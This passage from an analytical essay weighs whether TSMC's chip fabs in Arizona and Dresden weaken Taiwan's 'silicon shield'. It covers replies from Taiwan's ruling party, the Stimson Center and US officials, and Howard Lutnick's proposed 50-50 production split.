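But fabs abroad weaken Taiwan's protection only to the extent that Washington would defend the island for its chips. If Washington would intervene mainly to protect its alliances and position in Asia, moving some chip production to Arizona changes little. The shield also weakens gradually, which might encourage Beijing to wait rather than attack soon.

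The Dresden plant may reduce Europe's stake in Taiwan faster than its older technology suggests. Chen and Tsai write that the plant will specialize in mature chips for cars and industry, where a shortage is felt quickly. Europe will still need Taiwan's advanced chips, but a shortage of those would close fewer factories in the first weeks of a war. This could matter for sanctions, but it matters less for the military balance, since few people expect European forces to play a large part in defending Taiwan.

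### Does expansion bring Taiwan closer to its allies?

Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party rejected the dilution argument two days after the March 2025 announcement. It said TSMC had not become an American, Japanese or German company by investing abroad, and that Taiwan's chip industry had grown in research, technology and output. It also said the government, as a major TSMC shareholder, takes part in and reviews every large overseas investment.

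That growth does not answer the worry about dilution, which concerns how much other countries depend on Taiwan. Taiwan's industry could double while the United States became less dependent on it. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has a better reply. It thinks American production is unlikely to keep up with rising demand, so new fabs will supplement imports from Taiwan rather than replace them in the foreseeable future. In June 2026, David Feith, a former White House security official, similarly called Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain irreplaceable for now (Taipei Times, 2026). Both could be right for several years, but their arguments are less reassuring about the 2030s, when most of the planned Arizona fabs should be running.

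Another reply is that the fabs tie the United States and Taiwan together. The Arizona fabs depend on processes developed in Taiwan and on Taiwanese engineers to run them. Without Taiwan, they could probably keep making existing chips for some time, but TSMC would struggle to develop the next generation. That gives Washington a lasting interest in the island, though it will weaken if the planned research center in Arizona grows and more of TSMC's suppliers follow it abroad, as the experts cited by Hsueh and colleagues expect. In an emergency, the United States might also try to evacuate the engineers, which would take far fewer resources than defending Taiwan.

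Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, argued that moving production would make Taiwan safer. In September 2025 he said he had proposed a 50-50 split to Taiwan, with half of the chips Americans need made in the United States. He asked how the United States could protect Taiwan if it had to fetch its chips from the island during a war. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said a few days later that her negotiators had never agreed to such a split and would not.

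Lutnick is right that American forces could fight longer with a secure supply of chips. But the military's needs are small, and a few fabs could meet them without moving half of production. A 50-50 split would mainly protect American companies and consumers. Their dependence on Taiwan gives Washington a reason to defend it, and the split would weaken that reason.
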